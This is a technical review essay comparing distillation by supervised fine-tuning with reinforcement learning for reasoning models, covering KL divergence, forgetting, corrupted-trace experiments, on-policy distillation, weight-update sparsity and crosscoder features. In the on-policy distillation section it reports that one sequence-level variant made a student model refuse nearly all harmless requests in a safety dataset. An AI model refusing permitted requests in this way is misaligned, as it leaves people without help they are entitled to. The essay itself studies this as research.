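Suppose a base model can solve a certain kind of geometry problem by rewriting it in complex numbers, but does so in only one of every million attempts, and all its other attempts fail. The chance that a group of eight samples contains the strategy is about 1 in 125,000. In all the other groups, every answer is wrong, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers during training, so the strategy would have appeared about five times even if every question had called for it.

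SFT doesn't have to wait for the model to find the strategy, because a single teacher's trace that uses it is enough to start. To see how large the difference is, write *p* for the probability of the strategy and *z* for its log-odds, and treat the strategy as one choice. SFT pushes up log *p*. RL pushes up the expected reward, which here is *p* itself. The effect of a small change in *z* is

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1-p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

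When *p* is one in a million, the slope is almost 1 for SFT and about a millionth for RL. If each training step moves *z* by the slope, SFT raises the strategy's probability past 50% in 15 steps, while RL needs about a million on average. GRPO's reward scaling helps only a little, because a single right answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.65.

The example makes imitation look more powerful than it is, because training on a trace raises the probability of that one text, and the student may not use the strategy on new problems. The argument also depends on whether the trace contains a *kind* of step that the base model almost never takes. It proves little that the student would never have written its teacher's exact words, because any particular text of 5,000 tokens is extremely improbable, even under the model that wrote it.

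### Staying close to the base model

A related claim is that RL changes a model less. The usual measure of change is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in GRPO's penalty term:

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The KL divergence of *q* from *p* is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and large when *q* often produces answers that *p* rarely does. Suppose a base model gets a question right 20% of the time by one method, 5% by a second and one time in a million by a third. If RL removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in proportion, the trained model uses the first method about 80% of the time and the second about 20%. Its divergence from the base model is log(1/0.25), or about 1.4. A student that copies a teacher that always uses the third method is also right every time, but its divergence is log(1,000,000),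 or about 13.8.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that reweighting the model's own right answers in this way gives the smallest divergence of any perfect solution. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, a standard kind of RL converges to the nearest perfect solution the model can represent. They claim more broadly that models which stay close to their base retain more of their earlier knowledge.

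To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either GRPO or SFT. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so any closeness to the base model came from the method itself. The SFT traces for mathematics came from R1. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested each on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and coding. As the RL models improved on the new task, their older abilities hardly changed. The SFT models made similar gains but had large losses in their older abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

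The researchers then looked for the cause in a much smaller network, which learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones and could forget how to classify pictures of clothing. KL divergence from the base network, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

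RL differs from SFT in training on the model's own text and in penalising wrong answers, and experiments on the chemistry task tested these differences separately. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used outside text and penalised wrong answers behaved like SFT, so the source of the text made the difference. In the digit task, SFT on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the base network's outputs caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on an RL-trained network's outputs matched that network on both tasks.

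That last result suggests that a student can inherit an RL teacher's closeness to the base, but this may not make distilled reasoning models better proxies. Every network in the digit task was fine-tuned from the same small starting network. R1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and text typical of that model may be very different from what a Qwen or Llama model would produce. The mathematics runs are a better guide because they used R1's traces to train a Qwen model, and SFT did the most damage in those runs.

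Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds at frontier scale. Their theory and evidence are also slightly mismatched. The proof concerns the divergence of the trained model from the base, while the best predictor of forgetting is the divergence in the other direction, though the two did almost equally well in the digit task. A long RL run also need not stay close to the base model, and DeepSeek deliberately let R1-Zero drift. Closeness to the base is therefore better understood as a tendency of RL than as a property of every RL-trained model.

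### Memorising and generalising

The best-known statement of the contrast, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the same month as R1. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads both text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow directions through city streets. The researchers then tested it under different rules. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions but had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

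| Task under the new rules | Starting model (%) | After RL (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The card figures are success rates, and the navigation figures are accuracy per step. A fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is about what one would expect from a navigation model that keeps giving compass directions whatever the prompt asks for.

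The title claims more than the experiment can support. Both the SFT and RL runs started from a model that had already had some SFT, so the experiment compares more SFT with a switch to RL. When Chu and colleagues tried RL on the card game without any SFT, every run failed because the base model rambled and gave the checking program nothing to score. Even with SFT first, RL improved card game performance by only three or four points. RL also did not restore performance under the new rules in a model that SFT had already overfitted. As proxies, the RL models were mixed-recipe models.

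Later research has qualified the claim about SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance outside the training domain first dips during SFT on long traces, then recovers and overtakes the base model. Stopping at the dip can therefore make it look as if SFT only memorises. Training on checked traces improved performance across domains, even when the traces came from a toy arithmetic game, whereas training on low-quality solutions reduced it broadly. Stronger models learned procedures that transferred to other domains, while weaker models copied the wordiness of the traces.

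The timing is still disputed. Yu and colleagues cite another experiment in which performance outside the training domain rose first and fell later, and suggest that the choice of tasks may explain the disagreement. They also cite a case in which SFT on varied prompts generalised better than RL. For vision-language models, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the generalisation gap between SFT and RL by filtering the SFT data. This makes sense only if much of the gap comes from the data.

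This is fairly encouraging for the R1-Distill models, because their training on long, filtered traces over repeated passes looks much more like the conditions in which SFT generalises than like the card game. But the smallest students may have been weak enough to learn mostly the wordiness of the traces.

### Learning the form without the process

SFT rewards a student for matching the teacher's text, however the student produces it. The student could therefore learn to write like a reasoning model without learning to reason like one. Several groups have tested this by corrupting the teacher's reasoning traces before training students on them. If students learn mainly the form of the traces, corrupting the content while keeping the form should have little effect on their performance.

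In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and made many altered versions of the set. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of four benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 40.0 | 66.3 |
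| Traces with wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, worked solution kept | 13.3 | 49.5 |

Training on traces in which most of the digits were random still produced more than half of the average gain. Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain, even though the shuffled traces kept every sentence. When every digit was random, the model's performance collapsed, presumably because it also learned to write random answers. The differences between the milder kinds of damage are small, and ten points on AIME is only three questions, but the difference between damaging the content and damaging the order is much larger than that.

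The student may have learned only a form, or it may have already known its arithmetic and needed to learn when to check, when to give up on an approach and what to try next. The second reading fits better because the shuffled traces lacked a coherent order, and it is close to the view that training mostly organises what the base model has. But the experiment also produced a clear case of a student learning only the form. After Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps, the trained model used reflective words 45 times as often as the starting model and wrote nine times as much, yet it averaged 53.5%, lower than before training, so counting words like "wait" is a poor way to measure a student's reasoning.

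Traces with wrong answers can also beat correct human solutions. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained small models on solutions to competition mathematics written either by humans or by a stronger model. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, scored at best 17% after training on the human solutions and 23% after training on the stronger model's. Even training only on the stronger model's *failed* attempts worked better than training on the human solutions. They suggest this is partly because failed attempts contain many valid steps and partly because model-written text is closer to what the student would write anyway. Correctness still mattered on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number from three or four given ones, in which the base models scored almost nothing. Gemma-2-2B reached 36% after training on correct Countdown traces and 16% after training on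 wrong ones. So correctness seems to matter less when the student already has some skill at the task.

The most extreme result comes from models with no pretraining. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a step-by-step record of a standard search algorithm solving it, and the correct path. Because the algorithm has exact rules, a program could check every step the networks wrote. In a second version of the data, the researchers paired each maze with the record of a search through a different maze.

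On one type of maze, networks trained on the paths alone solved 10.0%, those trained on the true records solved 79.9%, and those trained on the swapped records solved 83.3%. None of the swapped networks' correct paths followed from a valid record, so the records didn't contribute a search that a reader could follow. On another type of maze, networks trained on the swapped records solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on the true ones.

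Valmeekam and colleagues then continued training with GRPO, which rewarded only correct paths. On the second type of maze, the accuracy of the networks trained on true records rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of their correct answers with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the first type, validity stayed at 97% to 98%. So RL didn't reliably restore the link between the written steps and the answer, and it sometimes weakened it. This undercuts the idea that distilled models are especially prone to writing steps that have the form of reasoning but little connection to the answer. However, the RL here followed imitation, so it can't show what RL from a base model would do. Tiny networks trained only on mazes are also very different from R1-Distill, though the researchers report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B.

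*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds a milder version of the problem in grade-school mathematics. Models trained on valid traces gave correct answers with valid traces on familiar problems, but the two no longer reliably occurred together on problems that needed more steps than any in training. More than half of the invalid traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic, and their only errors were in how the quantities in the problem depended on each other. The paper argues that qualities such as coherence can come from the training data without the model having worked anything out. It also warns that an invalid trace doesn't prove the absence of useful reasoning inside the model.

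A simpler limit of imitation is that a student can only copy what the traces contain. Yu and colleagues describe research in which models trained on perfect shortest solutions never learned to backtrack, while models trained with RLVR did. R1's traces contain a lot of backtracking, so its students could copy it.

### Can RL reach what the base model never samples?

The one-in-a-million example treats a strategy as a single choice, but most strategies have several parts, which RL may be able to learn separately. Suppose a strategy consists of six moves and the model makes each one 10% of the time, so that the full strategy still has a probability of one in a million. If easier problems need only one of the moves, a group of eight samples on such a problem contains a success 57% of the time, and RL can reward it. Once each move has reached 90%, the full strategy has a probability of 53%, even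 though it may never have appeared in a training sample.

Research on synthetic reasoning tasks supports something like this. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which RL extended a model's abilities if earlier SFT had taught it the basic skills separately, but generalised poorly if that SFT had used complete traces. They also describe a theoretical analysis in which RL first reinforces good moves that are already common and finds the best, rarer ones only after long exploration, and an experiment in which RL-trained models produced solutions absent from the base model. However, ordinary RL tends to narrow the range of answers a model samples, which makes long exploration harder to sustain, and the evidence from repeated sampling is mixed. The limit on RL is real when a strategy has no useful parts or its parts are never rewarded, but it is much weaker for a long run on questions of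 graded difficulty.

### How unfamiliar is the teacher's text?

The other half of the argument assumes that the teacher shows the student something new, but a strong student may already be familiar with most of it. Chandra and colleagues found that training loss started lower on model-written solutions than on human ones, so the students already gave the model-written text a higher probability. Li and colleagues got about the same gains from training a small LoRA correction on 7,000 QwQ traces as from full fine-tuning on 17,000. They take this as a sign that the student was learning a way of working rather than new knowledge. Like the rank-1 adapter results, this suggests that these students already had much of what they needed.

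However, a low average loss doesn't rule out a few steps that are foreign to the student. Suppose the student gives 1,000 tokens in a trace a probability of 0.9 each, and gives one more token, the decision to switch to complex numbers, a probability of one in a million. The average loss per token is 0.119. Without the decisive token it would be 0.105, a difference too small to notice in a training curve.

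Researchers could search R1's traces for steps to which Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigns almost no probability. They could then test whether R1-Distill-Qwen-7B takes those steps on new problems and whether Oat-Zero, its RL-trained counterpart, ever does.

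## The case that the two-way division is too coarse

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Oat-Zero are a useful pair because each had only one kind of reasoning training, while most reasoning models had more than one. On a third view, a model's full training history therefore predicts more about it than the label "distilled" or "RL-trained" does. That history covers whose text the model imitated, what earned a reward, how much of each kind of training it had, and in what order.

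### Mixed histories

R1 is an obvious example of a model trained both ways, since DeepSeek fine-tuned it on edited traces before RL and on filtered samples between RL stages. The Qwen team trained QwQ-32B on traces and then with RL, and used it to generate traces for its next flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team kept the flagship's first imitation stage small so that it would teach patterns of reasoning without limiting what RL could add. GRPO on 3,995 problems then raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. The team followed this with a second round of SFT, partly on traces the model had generated after RL, and a last round of RL on more than 20 kinds of task. Even the first imitation stage was indirectly shaped by RL, because QwQ-32B had been through RL before it generated the traces.

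Imitation can also enter earlier in training. Interconnects' *RL backlog*, a newsletter post from early 2025, describes distillation as very common at several stages after pretraining. It says DeepSeek probably trained on some OpenAI outputs, though not on o1's hidden reasoning. It also objects to DeepSeek's comparison of RL and distillation at 32 billion parameters, arguing that the distilled model should have been compared with Qwen2.5-32B trained using the full R1 recipe, which would probably have performed better. Most frontier systems have no comparable public training history.

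### How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation fits neither label well, and it is no longer a curiosity: *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the model families whose developers use it. One round goes like this:

1. The student receives a question and writes a response.
2. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, reads the response. At each position it computes how probable the student's next token would have been, given everything the student had written so far. The teacher writes nothing itself.
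3. Each token *y* earns a reward equal to the gap between the two models' log-probabilities:

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

4. Training makes tokens with high rewards more likely and tokens with low rewards less likely. The student then writes new responses with its new weights.

Suppose the student gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "hence" 0.3 and "wait" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The reward is log 4, or about +1.39, for writing "wait", −0.69 for "so" and zero for "hence". Weighted by how often the student writes each word, the average reward is −0.28, which is the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Researchers call this direction "reverse" because it averages over the student's choices. Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, and ordinary SFT on a teacher's traces amounts to minimising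 it.

Minimising the reverse KL at each position turns out to be a form of RL. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) gives the short derivation. Differentiating the divergence by the product rule produces two terms, and the second one vanishes because the student's probabilities always add up to one. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta D_{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_S}\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_S(v)\right]$$

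*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) points out that this is the same update used in REINFORCE, a classic RL algorithm, with the teacher's score in place of a check on the answer.

### Which parent does it take after?

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) places the method between RL and imitation. The student trains on text it generates, including its mistakes, as in RL, but every token gets a score that pulls the student towards a teacher, as in imitation. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that implementations also differ: some put the divergence between student and teacher into an RL reward, while others train on it directly as a loss.

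Unlike RLVR, the basic method does not check the answer. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the token scores as the teacher's local preferences rather than verified outcomes. A student that reaches the right answer through steps to which the teacher assigns low probability loses reward on those steps. The teacher's scores may also be unreliable on text unlike its own, and *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* argues that its guidance gets less faithful further into the student's response.

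How much the method resembles RL depends on the divergence. Take again a strategy that the student uses with probability *p*, one in a million, and suppose the teacher would use it with probability *q*, 90%, at the same point. With respect to the strategy's log-odds, the reverse KL has a slope of size

$$p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

or about 16 millionths. That is 16 times the slope for RL, but over 50,000 times smaller than the slope for imitation, which is *q* − *p*, or about 0.9. So a student that minimises reverse KL will be nearly as slow as an RL-trained model to pick up a strategy it almost never uses. If the developers switch to forward KL and still use the student's own text, the slope is 0.9 again wherever the student's text reaches that point.

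Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, proved a general version of this and tested it on code completion with programming interfaces published after the student's release. Students trained with forward KL learned the new interfaces, while those trained with reverse KL struggled. When the student was already fairly competent at a task, reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better.

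The choice of how to score tokens had a more alarming effect. The usual method scores each token separately, while a sequence-level version also gives each token credit for what comes after it, which favours tokens that lead to text on which student and teacher already agree. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher, Strauss and colleagues found that the sequence-level version made the student refuse nearly all the harmless requests in a safety dataset. The teacher refused only 17.5% of them, and students trained with the usual method did not show this near-total refusal. A study of refusals in "a model distilled on-policy from Qwen3-8B" could therefore get either result, depending on which version was used.

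With several teachers, off-policy and on-policy distillation have different target models. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the reverse-KL target is built from a geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. Suppose one teacher solves a problem by method A 79% of the time, by B 1% and by C 20%, and a second teacher has the rates for A and B swapped. A student that imitates equal amounts of text from both should learn the plain average, with C at 20%. The geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one, puts C at about 53%, although neither teacher uses C most often.

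Developers can avoid such averaging by sending each question to a teacher for its domain, as *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes. A single model might then have learned mathematics from one teacher and programming from another. Developers can also combine distillation and RL in the same run, which leaves no separate RL stage. LMSYS (2026) describes training software that does this by adding the teacher's guidance to GRPO or PPO.

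### Qwen3's small models

The Qwen team tested whether the on-policy phase of its small-model recipe was worthwhile. It took the 8-billion-parameter model after the imitation phase and trained it further in two ways, with RL or with on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and code questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Processor hours |
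|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Imitation, then RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than RL on every test and used a tenth of the processor time. But it requires a strong teacher, and the 1,800 hours presumably don't include the time spent training one. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also highlights pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is right. With on-policy distillation, it rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while with RL it did not change. Each of those rises is one question out of 30, so they are weak evidence.

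All three models in the table are "distilled" in some sense, and the last two both trained on their own text. Yet their scores on a test differ by up to ten points, and the best of them does not clearly fit either category of the two-way division.

### Several recipes from one starting model

The French company Mistral published an unusually direct comparison of training recipes in *Magistral* (2025). It first trained Magistral Medium by RL, with no traces from an existing reasoning model, which raised the AIME 2024 score from 26.8% to 73.6%. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so only the reasoning stage relied on RL alone. Mistral then trained the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3 in three ways: by SFT on Magistral Medium's traces, by RL, and by SFT followed by RL.

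| Benchmark | SFT (%) | RL (%) | SFT, then RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single answer | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, single answer | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| MATH-500 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 95.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |

SFT and RL scored almost the same on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek had found a gap of 25.6 points at a similar model size. The gap therefore seems to depend a lot on how well each team ran its RL. Averaging the SFT and RL models' scores also doesn't predict how the combined model performs. It beat both on programming, matched the RL model on science questions, and scored below both on the majority vote, though by only one or two questions.

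The comparison isn't strictly matched. Mistral used a broad range of questions for SFT and a small set of hard ones for RL, and it picked the SFT checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score. The model's responses were also much less varied after SFT, so Mistral had to loosen the upper clipping limit in the RL stage to encourage exploration. The order of training therefore affected the RL setup as well as its results.

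The details of the reward matter too. In Mistral's early RL runs, the model mixed English, Chinese and Russian within a response, much as R1-Zero had mixed languages. The mixing nearly stopped after Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into other languages and added a small reward for keeping to one language. A researcher therefore cannot tell whether a model mixes languages just from knowing that it was RL-trained.

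The RL part of a mixed recipe can be small. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes two 14-billion-parameter models from Microsoft. Microsoft trained the first, Phi-4-reasoning, on o3-mini's responses to more than 1.4 million prompts. It then trained that model for 90 steps of GRPO to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 64 mathematics problems per step and eight answers per problem. That is about 46,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. The GRPO stage raised the AIME score by more than 10%, and further steps brought no more gains. However, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best AIME 2024 score, and they warn that two averages of five runs on AIME can differ by 5 to 10 points.

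The "plus" model also writes about 1.5 times as many tokens. The particular reward used in its RL training encouraged this. A very short wrong answer scored −1, and the penalty shrank to −0.5 as a wrong answer approached 3,702 tokens. Wrong answers grew faster than right ones. R1-Zero's responses also grew longer under RL without a rule like this, so the rule is probably only part of the explanation.

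The label "distilled" covers as wide a range of training as "RL-trained" does. Phi-4-reasoning's training data included o3-mini's answers to safety prompts that contained detailed guidelines. Microsoft removed the guidelines before training so that the student would learn the behaviour without being told the rules. Abdin and colleagues report that the model tends to recite versions of the guidelines in its reasoning traces. The R1-Distill models also learned to reason by SFT alone, but they have no such safety training on record and may well reason differently about a harmful request.

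### What pure cases are for

Defenders of the two-way division can accept all of this and reply that a difference of degree can still be large. The R1-Distill models made no RL attempts, while R1-Zero made millions.

They can also point out that nobody can learn what one ingredient does from models that contain all of them. If R1 backtracks, the cause could be the cold-start traces, the RL or the filtered samples, and only a model like R1-Zero can show that RL without a cold start is enough. The Magistral comparison is informative because it includes models trained with SFT alone and RL alone, as well as the finished Magistral Small, which had both. In a separate experiment, Mistral reports that a 24-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% on AIME 2024 before training. If the three recipes started from about there, SFT alone added 33 points, RL alone added 34, and the two together added only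 38 or 39. Much of the improvement from SFT and RL seems to overlap on this test, though adding both gains in full would have required a score of 99%, so some of the overlap may be a ceiling effect.

This reply is convincing about finding causes, but less so about choosing proxies. A frontier system with an unknown and probably mixed recipe may resemble neither pure case, and the R1-Distill models, the most popular proxies, are pure cases of imitation. Mistral's open-weight Magistral Small has a training history more like R1's. Researchers could also run a simple first test on sibling models by taking a steering vector from Phi-4-reasoning and trying it on the "plus" version. Failure would be much more informative than success, because it would mean that even a brief RL stage can stop a finding from transferring, while success would be weak evidence about models with long RL runs, since only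 90 steps separate the siblings.

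## What each training method does to weights and features

When a distilled model and an RL-trained model share a base model, researchers can compare each with the base by counting the weights that training changed and checking which features appeared, disappeared or changed in strength. A finding about the distilled model's features is more likely to hold for the RL-trained model if both kept most of the base's weights and features.

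### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after training. Their measure is update sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves alone:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of weights that changed}}{\text{total number of weights}}$$

A weight counts as unchanged here if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Across ten models, RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. For R1-Zero, the share was 86.0%. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

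The count uses a broad definition of RL that includes DPO and similar methods. These train a model on a fixed set of responses marked as better or worse, with no new attempts by the model. Developers trained six of the ten models this way. In the other four, which learned from their own attempts, the unchanged share ranges from 68.5% to 86.0%.

The comparison with SFT isn't matched either. Most of the models went through SFT first and then RL on different data, so they already knew much of the task when RL began. R1-Zero is an important exception, because its RL started from the base model. Mukherjee and colleagues also found sparse updates after SFT on a model's own filtered answers. They think the main cause of sparsity is training on text close to what the model would write anyway, and they found that KL penalties and gradient clipping made little difference. Their explanation fits Shenfeld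 and colleagues' finding that the source of the text determined how much a model forgot. If this explanation is right, distillation from a teacher that writes much like the student might also change relatively few of the student's weights.

A sparse update can still have high rank. The rank of a change to a weight matrix is the number of independent directions along which it acts. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, changing only the 4,096 weights on the diagonal alters 0.02% of the matrix but acts along 4,096 directions. A rank-1 adapter like those in Ward and colleagues' experiment acts along a single direction, even though it can change all 16.8 million weights. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank and were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

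The base model partly determines which weights RL changes. In two experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues recorded which weights RL had changed, froze all the others and repeated the training. The second model scored at least as well as the first, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the first. When they changed only the random seed, about 60% of the weights changed in one run were also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

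### Rounding and learning rates

Some of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually release models in bfloat16, a number format with two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values depends on their size and is about 0.00012 for values near 0.02. Rounding erases any change smaller than half that gap.

At each training step, common optimisers move a weight by very roughly the learning rate. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000001, a weight near 0.02 would need about 60 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed. At 0.00005, a rate used for SFT, two steps would be enough.

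Training software often keeps a second, more precise copy of the weights, where small changes add up even while the rounded copy stays the same. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main control on sparsity. In its GRPO runs, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so rates low enough for stable RL also produce sparse updates. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) followed RL checkpoints of models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and found that sparsity fell as training went on.

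RL still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT when the changes are counted more carefully. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 is too generous for very small weights, because a weight near 0.0005 can move by two of its own rounding steps and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a test that accounts for the size of each weight. By this count, SFT typically left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged, and RL left 36% to 92%. People download and run the rounded weights, so the sparsity of the changes is real in the released model, even if the higher-precision copy changed more widely.

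A solid difference remains between SFT and RL as developers practise them. Nobody can yet attribute it to the reward, because the two methods also differ in learning rate, number of steps and source of text. Running SFT at RL's learning rate for the same number of steps would separate some of these causes.

### One base model, one set of questions

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on features. They trained their own models instead of using released ones, making an SFT version and an RL version of both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B from the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used correct traces written by Qwen3-32B. For RL, they used GRPO with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They trained each version for one pass over the problems.

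The comparison matches base model, size and questions, but not learning rate, which was 50 times higher for SFT (0.00005) than for RL (0.000001).

To compare features across models, the researchers used a crosscoder. Separate SAEs would learn separate dictionaries, with no guarantee that feature 2,026 in one means the same as feature 2,026 in the other. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. For each token it reads both sets of activations, computes a single list of feature strengths *f*, and rebuilds the activations of each model *i* with that model's own set of vectors:

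$$\hat{a}^{(i)} = W^{(i)} f + b^{(i)}$$

Every feature therefore has one vector for the base model and one for the tuned model. Shi and colleagues compared the sizes of the two:

$$\mathrm{NRN} = \frac{\|w_{\text{tuned}}\|}{\|w_{\text{base}}\| + \|w_{\text{tuned}}\|}$$

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. If the tuned model's vector is four times as large, the score is 0.8. A score near 1 marks a feature found only in the tuned model, and a score near 0 marks one that the tuned model has dropped.

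Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT also produced many features above 0.8, some close to 1, and a noticeable number near 0, while RL produced few at either extreme. A second crosscoder, covering the base, SFT and RL models together, showed the same pattern, as did a repeat of the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Earlier work by Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), who assembled the 47,000 problems, is consistent with this. They linked the loss of general abilities after SFT to larger shifts in a model's representations and output probabilities. Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis measures overall drift and doesn't identify the features responsible.

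The crosscoder result may be somewhat exaggerated. A learning rate 50 times higher will usually move a model further, whatever the method. Half of the crosscoders' training text was R1's reasoning traces, which probably resemble what the SFT models learned to write more than what the RL models write. That could make features new to SFT easier to find.

Shi and colleagues also listed the 50 most distinctive features at each of five checkpoints per run. Under SFT the list settled early, while under RL it changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until late in training. This evidence is weaker because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder. The researchers warn that features from separate crosscoders don't correspond by number, but they don't explain how they matched features here.

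### How the trained models scored

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B: base | SFT | RL | Qwen2.5-7B: base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (%) | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (%) | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ (%) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

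The last three benchmarks test everyday and scientific knowledge, which neither kind of training covered. SFT lowered all of these scores. RL preserved or improved them, except for a small drop on CommonsenseQA for the larger model.

The RL models also did better than the SFT models at mathematics, whereas DeepSeek found that distillation did better than RL. These SFT models are poor stand-ins for the R1-Distill series. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, against 13.3% for the 7-billion-parameter SFT model, though its base model was specialised for mathematics. Shi and colleagues' SFT runs were also much shorter than DeepSeek's, and might have ended during the early dip in general performance that *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* describes. The R1-Distill models could have even more new features than these SFT models, or could have recovered some of the old ones.

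Some of the gains may have little to do with reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so the smaller base model's 20.1% is about what guessing would give. The larger base model scored 77.6%, so the smaller one probably had some relevant knowledge too. RL may have trained the smaller model to choose one of the listed options.

### Do the features cause the improvement?

Shi and colleagues next looked for features that explain why RL on mathematics helped with other subjects. For each of five non-mathematical benchmarks, they took the questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model got wrong. They measured how much stronger each feature was in the RL model at the last token, and kept the features that scored above 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the features that passed on all five benchmarks, 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

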